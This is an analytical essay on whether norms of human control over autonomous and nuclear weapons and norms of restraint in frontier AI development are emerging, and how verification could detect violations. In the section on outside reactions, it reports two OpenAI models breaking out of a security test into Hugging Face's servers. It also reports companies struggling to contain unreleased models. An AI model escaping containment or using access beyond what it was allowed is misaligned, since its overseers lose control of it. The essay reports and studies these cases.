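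Norms can be divided into *fundamental norms*, such as the protection of civilians, and *procedural norms*, which are standards for carrying out a particular task. Suppose an air force buys a missile-defense system that identifies threats faster than its crew can. The crew learns to trust the system's classification and to intervene only if something looks wrong. The air force then makes this normal practice in its manuals and training, and other air forces buy similar systems. When diplomats later discuss human control, governments insist that any new rule must allow the systems they already own. The level of control those systems provide becomes acceptable without anyone having argued for it in public.

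Air defense is the best evidence for this account. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021) examines how decades of automation have reduced the role of operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew, though formally in control, had only seconds to decide whether to trust that classification and little basis for overruling it.

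If Bode and Huelss are right, a permissive norm can spread while support for a restrictive one grows at the UN. The weakening of the September 2026 text fits their argument, since a government whose systems aren't explainable has a reason to remove the word "explainable". But ordinary bargaining by powerful states that want to avoid restrictions could also explain it, without any new norm.

Their argument also has to avoid the circularity that Finnemore and Sikkink warned about. Widespread use of autonomous weapons would show a regularity of behavior, but an army might adopt them only because its enemy had. Showing that practice had created a norm would require separate evidence that officials consider low levels of human control *appropriate*. Insisting that a treaty exempt existing air defenses is some evidence of that belief. Officers criticizing a colleague for insisting on approving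 each target would also be evidence. So far, the evidence for the practice is clearer than the evidence for a shared belief that it is right.

There is a roughly 80 percent chance that the restrictive norm is still in the emergence stage. It has norm entrepreneurs, an organizational home and a growing group of committed states. But several of the states that make these weapons oppose binding limits, the United States has moved away from the norm, and reported violations bring little criticism of particular governments. Most of the remaining 20 percent is the chance that an early cascade has begun, because the number of states ready to negotiate rose from 42 to 76 in a year. Some of that increase may reflect the approaching conference, just as Axworthy's deadline hurried governments toward the mine ban. Internalization across the international system is very unlikely.

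### Human control over nuclear weapons

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the norm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision. The Seoul blueprint also included the principle.

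In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The plenary adopted it in December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine states that voted against it in the plenary. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

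Britain, France and the United States opposed a resolution on human control three years after promising such control. The resolution's wording may explain why. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the operative text. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which covers warning software and communication networks as well as the decision to launch. The demand also applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear powers often dislike in UN texts. A government could object to either part and still insist that only its president may order a strike.

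The vote is still evidence about the norm's strength, because these governments preferred their own promises to a demand from the Assembly. The United States had shown similar reluctance in 2023. Its February draft declaration on responsible military AI included the nuclear principle, but the version it opened for endorsement that November did not. The American promises were also made under Biden, so they are weaker evidence about his successor's views.

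Researchers can't measure compliance directly because governments keep their command systems secret. The most revealing case is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could transmit launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet officials considered making it fully automatic but decided to leave the final step to officers in a bunker. They rejected full automation even though it would have guaranteed retaliation, and they did so decades before diplomats discussed AI.

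States may have kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands more because they feared a technical error than because they thought machines shouldn't make such decisions. Political leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, because a machine that can start a nuclear war takes power away from them. The restraint could therefore survive without any norm, as T. V. Paul's "tradition" of nuclear non-use might survive without a taboo.

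The norm is young as an explicit agreement among states, but it may be much older as an assumption among officials. Most nuclear-armed states have voted against a broad version of it, though hardly anyone openly argues that a computer should decide. A reasonable estimate is a 60 percent chance that the norm is still emerging, 15 percent that it is cascading and 25 percent that the officials who matter have already internalized its narrow form. Confidence is lower than for autonomous weapons because the best evidence is in classified files, which the nine governments that hold them have little reason to open soon.

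## The record on restraint in developing the most capable AI

UN votes roughly measure what states think about AI in war, but there is no comparable series of votes on whether to hold back from making AI more capable. The organizations that would have to hold back are mostly companies. A few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable systems, known as *frontier models*. The evidence on restraint therefore comes from open letters, speeches, laws, and what these companies promise and do.

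### Three candidate norms

Campaigners have proposed at least three AI restraint norms for frontier development, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The broadest norm is that nobody should build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, until there is good evidence that people can control it. By Jurkovich's definition of a norm, the weak point of this one is the action it prohibits. Developers can't be sure how capable a model will be before they train it, so others might identify a violator only after the damage is done.

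A narrower proposal is that developers must not cross certain *red lines*, such as building a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. Violations would be fairly easy to identify if governments named the lines, but people often endorse "red lines" without naming any.

The most specific proposal is that a company should pause when a model reaches a level of danger the company defined in advance and the company's safeguards are not good enough for that level. The actor, the action and the trigger are clear. But the company sets the threshold itself and can change it as its models get close.

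A duty to publish safety reports or test models is not a restraint norm, because a company could report that its model is dangerous and go on training it. Such duties still provide evidence, since without published test results outsiders could not tell whether a company had crossed its own threshold and so could not criticize it for failing to pause. A government can also offer transparency as a less demanding substitute for limits. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who spoke to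 the press with him that day. The accord suggests that companies accept some scrutiny, but agreeing to reviews does not commit them to stop.

### Declarations without states

The two best-known declarations date from autumn 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and 70 organizations signed it at launch. In October the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it.

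None of the 193 states signed either declaration, but this is not directly comparable to the treaty counts for land mines or nuclear weapons, because the organizers were collecting signatures from individuals and addressing governments. The deadline in the red lines call is more informative. With less than a month to go, governments have not reached the requested agreement.

The signatories of the superintelligence statement were unusually varied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. Simmons and Jo would count this variety in the norm's favor. However, few of the signatories run a company that would have to stop anything, so the list has the same weakness as the list of parties to the nuclear ban treaty. Even a signature from someone who does run such a company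 may mean little. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

The norm of pausing at a threshold has better formal support, though mainly from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying such thresholds, which is a much smaller step than requiring anyone to stop at them.

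### What Chinese officials and state media have said

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, judged that no outlet of this authority had used stronger language on existential risk, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

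The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and unequal access to computing. Qing Yuan recommends red lines but names none, and also wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The essay proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health. A word count would record support for red lines, but a person coding the essay by hand would find no act that developers are supposed to avoid, apart from losing control of AI in general.

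Other Chinese texts are more explicit about development. In July 2026 the journal's website published an article by 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). Zhong Yan's answer to the risk is to govern AI faster and keep it under human control, and by no means to refuse to develop or use it. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in an interview that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own. State media printed an argument for slowing down, which is some evidence that the subject is open to discussion in China, but the Party's own journal has not made that argument.

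President Xi has consistently called for control of AI. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that he called for AI safeguards at the White House in September, and he called for human control again when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November. "Human control" is compatible with building systems of any capability, as long as somebody claims to control them.

### What the American president has said

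Trump's statements on AI in autumn 2026 were mixed. On September 22 he told the UN that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Two days later, before meeting Xi, he said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi asked for safeguards the same day, so one leader's account of another's position is poor evidence of that position. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments then agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

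In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As jacquesthibs points out, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. None of these reports mentions a limit on how capable AI may become.

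A change in official American vocabulary can now mislead anyone who codes speeches. On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*, 2026), but they produce a vast number of documents. An automated search for "superintelligence" that also matches the two-word spelling would show a sudden rise in attention to the subject, even though the documents might be about ordinary programs such as tax software.

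The same problem affects Trump's best-known remark on the subject, that he is "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Taken literally, the remark openly rejects the norm against building superintelligence, but Trump may mean only that he likes AI. His opposition to global regulation is clearer evidence that the United States, a critical state for all three norms, does not support international limits on development.

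### Which laws would stop development?

Many governments now regulate AI, but few of the main laws and bills would let anyone stop a company from training a model. A researcher who counted AI laws might therefore overestimate how well institutionalized restraint is.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Could it stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks | Not directly, though the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
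| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies that sign the safety chapter proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | Yes, but the company makes the judgment, and signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release | It could block release |
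| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US bill, 2026) | A halt to building new AI data centers until safeguards are in place | Indirectly, by limiting computing power |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Security assessments for services offered to the public | No, they exempt research that a developer does not offer to the public |

Most of these laws apply when a company sells or releases a model. That made sense when the main worry was what customers would do with it. But a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, and a company that kept its most capable system for internal research would escape many of the restrictions.

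California has made it a legal duty for AI developers to disclose information, but not to hold back dangerous models. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill from the same senator that relies on publication and reporting. Newsom had other objections to SB 1047, including its focus on only the largest models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the limits on release led to the veto.

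The EU code comes closest to putting a restraint norm in writing, because it covers development as well as release. How much it restrains companies depends on how they define an acceptable risk. On Cortell and Davis's scale, the norm would have at most moderate salience, because enforcement is weak and other policies encourage companies to build faster.

### How well companies keep their promises

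Three studies from 2025 score companies on their voluntary commitments or safety plans. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scores sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

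A zero in that study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't disclose it, which is plausible for security measures. More importantly, the White House promises covered things such as testing, security and sharing information, so a company could have scored 100 percent without agreeing to stop developing the most capable AI.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, assesses twelve of the documents in which companies describe their danger thresholds and safeguards, as the Seoul commitments required. It uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to specify the capability thresholds at which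 they would pause development, which seriously weakens the claim that sixteen companies adopted a pausing norm in 2024.

In December 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute organized the statement against superintelligence, so it had a reason to prefer a harsh index, although it did not assign the grades.

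These scores don't measure how often companies pause when they have promised to. Measuring that would require counting the times a company reached its own threshold without adequate safeguards, and outsiders know of very few possible cases. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold for helping people make dangerous weapons. It added stricter safeguards and released the model, as its policy allowed, so the case doesn't show whether it would have paused if the safeguards had not been ready. Even if a company had reached its threshold without adequate safeguards three times and paused each time, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its chance of breaking its promise would be 63 percent.

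### How companies explain continuing

Anthropic is the most useful company to study because it has stated its commitments in the most detail. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this unilateral promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

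On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company has observed a large enough speed-up in AI development or expects one. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

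The filing concedes the central fact, so it does not count as denial, but its emphasis on expectations makes the threshold sound more distant. Under the revised policy, meeting the threshold did not automatically require a pause. A researcher measuring compliance with Anthropic's written policy could therefore find no violation, while one measuring the norm campaigners want would see a company pass its own danger threshold and carry on. These findings would differ partly because the company had changed the policy nine months earlier.

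The admission is also less voluntary than it looks, because a company that hides an important risk from investors can face lawsuits. Its lawyers would probably have wanted the disclosure even if nobody at the company believed in pausing. The admission is good evidence of a strong norm of honesty toward shareholders.

Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies had described widespread fear about unreleased models. The companies had struggled to contain these models in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it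 safe and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow for more security.

The ordering of excuses developed for violations by states fits these explanations only loosely, because most of the speakers were not answering a formal accusation. The closest matches are these:

| Speaker | Explanation or statement | Closest response |
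|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stopping alone would not help while rivals continue | Claimed exception |
| Anthropic's filing, November 2026 | It has met the threshold, based on expectations, under a revised policy | Reinterpretation |
| OpenAI's reply to Axios | New requirements could slow releases | Reinterpretation, since employees were also worried about training |
| Anthropic's reply to Axios | Responsibility begins in training, and it may hold back | Accepts the norm but keeps the decision for itself |
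| Leading Chinese developers | They intend to let AI improve itself | No explanation |

The source for the last row is jacquesthibs, who reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Many campaigners would draw a red line at self-improving AI. These companies offered no excuse, which suggests that they did not expect their audience to want one. American companies do seem to expect at least their own employees and the press to want one.

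An incident in July 2026 tested how outsiders would react to a dangerous capability. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan, writing for a Party website, recounts that researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to see what they could do, but had not allowed them direct access to the internet. Zhong Yan had good reason to embarrass an American company, and did blame the US approach to regulation for paying too little attention to safety. But the article did not accuse OpenAI of building something that nobody should build, which is a bad sign for any norm against developing such models.

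### An emerging norm or only advocacy?

The evidence that a norm is emerging comes mainly from people inside the industry. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. His post had 170 million views within days, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, although he defended the company's intentions. That month Amodei wrote in an essay that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities, as quoted in *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his own chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development.

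This resembles the emergence stage in some detail. Coxon is a norm entrepreneur with unusual expertise, and he named the companies he thought were violating a standard. The employees who spoke to Mills also criticized their employers. Jurkovich asks for this kind of evidence, and there is more of it here than for autonomous weapons. The employees also took a risk by speaking, while a celebrity who signs an open letter usually doesn't. But they chose to talk to a reporter, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

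One reason to think support for restraint is only advocacy is that no government has endorsed a ban on superintelligence in either of the 2025 declarations. The American president also opposes global regulation, and the Party journal that warned about human extinction did not call for a slowdown. Amodei's proposals, as Ferguson describes them, are for evaluators inside companies, common safety standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. All three could help slow development, but the first two are closer to review than to restraint. Industry-wide limits could also suit companies that are already ahead, since a freeze would preserve their lead.

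Leaders' statements would be better evidence of a norm if making them required more sacrifice. Suppose frontier companies either share a norm of slowing down or only want to look responsible. A chief executive might have a 60 percent chance of calling for a slowdown if companies share the norm and a 40 percent chance if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A company might have a 30 percent chance of abandoning an expensive training run because it was too dangerous if companies share the norm and a 2 percent chance if they don't, a ratio of 15. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why abandoning one such run would be stronger evidence than many calls for a slowdown. Anthropic's delay to pre-training falls somewhere between the two. It involved a real sacrifice, but companies also postpone projects to improve security for ordinary commercial reasons.

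Part of the disagreement is about the word "norm", which Jurkovich would not apply to a standard until some community shared it. Safety-minded researchers at a few Western companies are the community most likely to share a standard now. Even they disagree about whether to stop training, train without releasing, or continue with better safeguards, and each answer implies a different rule.

Among states, the ban on superintelligence and the red lines are both almost certainly (about 97 percent) still in the emergence stage. No government has adopted the ban, and most of those that endorse red lines have not drawn any for frontier development. The remaining 3 percent allows for secret agreements between governments.

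The norm of pausing at a threshold is harder to assign to a stage because its main adopters are companies. On one day in 2024, sixteen companies made promises that looked like the start of a cascade, but most never specified when they would stop, and Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. A reasonable estimate is a 65 percent chance that this norm never got beyond emergence, 25 percent that it began to spread among companies and is now regressing, and 10 percent that an early cascade is still under way.

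## Observations that would show a norm of AI restraint advancing or retreating

The probabilities for each AI restraint norm should change with new evidence, but someone who hopes for a norm can find encouragement in almost any speech. Researchers can guard against this by writing down in advance which observations would change their minds and in which direction. They first need to specify which act the norm forbids, whom it binds, which states and companies are critical, and how anyone would detect a violation.

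### Naming the forbidden act

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a range of international agreements that Dario Amodei set out in his September essay. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. He considers a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development the most difficult. Governments could ban AI-made biological weapons without restricting anything the leading companies plan to do, so a researcher who waits for just any "AI agreement" might mistake a shallow one for restraint.

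Some wordings of the norm cannot be tested. Sam Altman said that AI development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have been. A testable version would name a baseline, such as the average growth in training computation over the past three years. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how governments could similarly turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check.

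The tests below use one norm, the *training limit*, as an example. Under it, a developer must not begin a training run above a published amount of computation until outside evaluators have approved its safeguards. Developers can estimate a run's computation before starting it, though computation is an imperfect measure of danger.

The training limit binds both the companies that train the models and the governments that would have to enforce it. Researchers should record company and government conduct separately. If a company secretly exceeded the limit and its government prosecuted it, the company would have violated the norm while the government upheld it.

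### Which actors are critical?

By Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, the United States and China are critical states for the training limit because their companies build the leading models. A few other places are critical because of what they manufacture. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC is based in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and two of the memory firms in South Korea. These governments could help enforce a limit by controlling exports, but a count of UN members would leave out Taiwan.

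The list of critical companies is also short. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six American companies that signed that month's accord with Trump: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

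Counting states is of little use when so few actors are critical. If every UN member except the United States and China adopted the training limit, it would have 191 of 193 states, but the leading developers could carry on as before unless the chip-making states cut off their supplies. The land mine ban spread despite American, Russian and Chinese opposition, but the states that joined could save lives by giving up their own mines, whereas most states have no frontier training runs to give up. Counting states is more useful for autonomous weapons, which many countries can make or buy.

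A better count for the training limit would weight each actor by its computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. This measure could still be misleading, because 100,000 hidden chips would be only half a percent of the total but might be enough to train a dangerous model.

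Companies also adopt and abandon norms differently from states. Parliaments don't ratify their promises, and a chief executive can withdraw one in a blog post. Campaigners can pressure them directly, as Finnemore and Sikkink note environmentalists did over McDonald's sandwich containers. But a limit that a few companies agree among themselves may work like a cartel. Amodei wants the American government to let frontier companies coordinate despite antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of companies would then write the rules for everyone. Support from companies that are behind, and that the limit would keep from catching up, would therefore be better evidence of a shared norm than support from those already ahead.

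### What monitors could detect

If researchers find no violations, they need to know whether anyone would have noticed one. Under the White House accord, companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These evaluators might well notice a forbidden training run, but only at companies that gave them access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight.

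A secret data center can be hard to find. AI researchers often measure a data center's size by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 of them, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers. A facility with 1,000 is much harder to tell from an ordinary building, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. If the owner conceals the site, monitors can't rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

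Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a specific limit of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. How hard such a ban is to enforce depends on how many chips a violator would need. If *C* is the limit, *N* the number of chips and *r* the useful operations each chip performs per second, a run reaches the limit after *C*/(*Nr*) seconds. The table assumes *r* is 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed.

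| Chips | Can monitors find them, if nobody conceals them? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Often not | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Probably not | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A violator would need about 80,000 chips to exceed the highest limit within a year, and that many would be difficult to hide. But a violator with only 1,000 chips, which satellites might miss, could exceed the lowest limit in about a month. Finding no violations is therefore weaker evidence of compliance when the limit is stricter.

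Violators could also try to hide data centers in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data center on the seabed could support a training run on 100,000 H100 equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably detect it only in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones look more promising, and combining several detection methods would make evasion much harder.

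*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of trying to find rogue data centers. That should work fairly well for new chips, because few factories make them. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, since hundreds of thousands or even millions of them have no publicly known owner.

Restrictions on research would be even harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) catalogs 28 possible methods. According to an analysis it cites, developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method can reliably find a cluster that small. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have the best chance of exposing secret projects. Evaluators could also test new models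 for improvements that permitted research can't explain. Such an improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that whistleblowers will come forward, because states would sign it only if concern about AI were already widespread. That assumption is plausible while secret projects need many people. If AI systems do most AI research, a project might employ very few people who could report it.

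Other researchers are more optimistic about large facilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. But the task may get harder in the meantime. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 after about 2.1 years. The Mine Ban Convention took about 2.4 years from Axworthy's invitation to its entry into force, which is very fast for a treaty. If an AI treaty took as long, the same model would need only about 7,000 chips by the time the treaty came into force, fewer than satellites can reliably detect.

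AI companies also move faster than legislatures. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that the leading AI companies now use them to write most of their software. Researchers should therefore expect company decisions and executive orders to show a change in the norm before treaties do.

### The tests

The table lists observations that would suggest the training limit was moving from one stage to another.

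| Change | Treaties and adopters | Votes and speeches | Domestic law | Compliance | Excuses and reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into emergence | A government proposes a treaty with a numerical limit | American or Chinese officials discuss the number, even to oppose it | A legislature debates a bill that contains it | One company publishes the size of its runs and stays below the limit | Critics name a company that exceeded it |
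| Past the tipping point | The United States and China accept a limit that rules out runs their companies had planned | Leaders argue about the level of the limit, not whether to have one | Both countries give an agency the power to stop a run | Companies leave chips idle rather than exceed the limit | A violator denies the breach instead of defending it, and governments criticize breaches by their own allies |
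| Into internalization | Governments renew the limit without a dispute | Officials rarely mention the limit, though they all know it | Engineering courses teach it as a matter of routine | Engineers refuse forbidden work without being told to | A manager who proposes exceeding it loses colleagues' respect |
| Backward | A state that accepted the limit withdraws, or raises it just before a large run | Leaders who endorsed the limit call it obsolete | A government grants exemptions or stops funding inspectors | Companies that used to comply exceed the limit without any new threat | Violators defend themselves openly and other governments say nothing |

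The table leaves out public opinion because support for restraint is already high. In a poll cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Another poll with a similar result would add little evidence about whether the norm was advancing.

A single entry is not enough to conclude that the norm has changed stage. Suppose each of the five entries in a row has a 10 percent chance of appearing within a year even if the norm's stage is not changing. If the entries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, but the chance of seeing three or more is under 1 percent. They won't be fully independent, because one decision in Washington could produce a speech, a law and a halted training run. A sensible rule would require three entries, involving at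 least two critical actors, to appear by a date the researcher chooses in advance.

The "backward" row applies only to actors that had accepted the norm. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26, 2026, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI and compared fears about it to hoaxes. His statement is good evidence that the training limit has not passed its tipping point, but it doesn't show the norm retreating, because the United States had never accepted such a limit.

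A diplomatic text that defines a forbidden act would be useful evidence of progress, but a meeting alone should not count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the new U.S.-China dialogue to meet by November. Such a meeting could suit both governments whether or not they intended to limit anything.

An accident could speed up the norm's emergence. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread most easily when they protect vulnerable people from physical harm and the link between cause and harm is short. Warnings about superintelligence mostly concern future harm that would take many steps to occur. If an AI system killed identifiable people, governments might respond quickly. Researchers would then need to check whether those governments had limited training or only banned the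 use that caused the deaths.

### Rival explanations for restraint

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned many promising technologies. But people also drop technologies because they cost too much or don't work well. Strong signs of a norm of AI restraint have similar alternative explanations.

| Strong sign | Rival explanation | What would help tell them apart |
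|---|---|---|
| A company halts a training run | Cost, a lack of chips or a technical failure | Whether it had working chips and enough money to continue |
| A company keeps a finished model private | Commercial secrecy | Whether it also stops using the model internally |
| A leading state accepts a costly limit | A bargaining position | Whether it keeps the limit after the talks end |
| Companies obey a new law | Fear of liability | Whether they behave the same way where the law doesn't apply |
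| A violator denies a breach | Fear of lawsuits or of losing investors | Whether it also denies it privately to people who can't sue or sell shares |
| A government criticizes an ally's company | Commercial rivalry | Whether it criticizes its own companies for the same thing |
| Engineers refuse work | Exhaustion or a better job offer | Whether they refuse similar work at their next employer |

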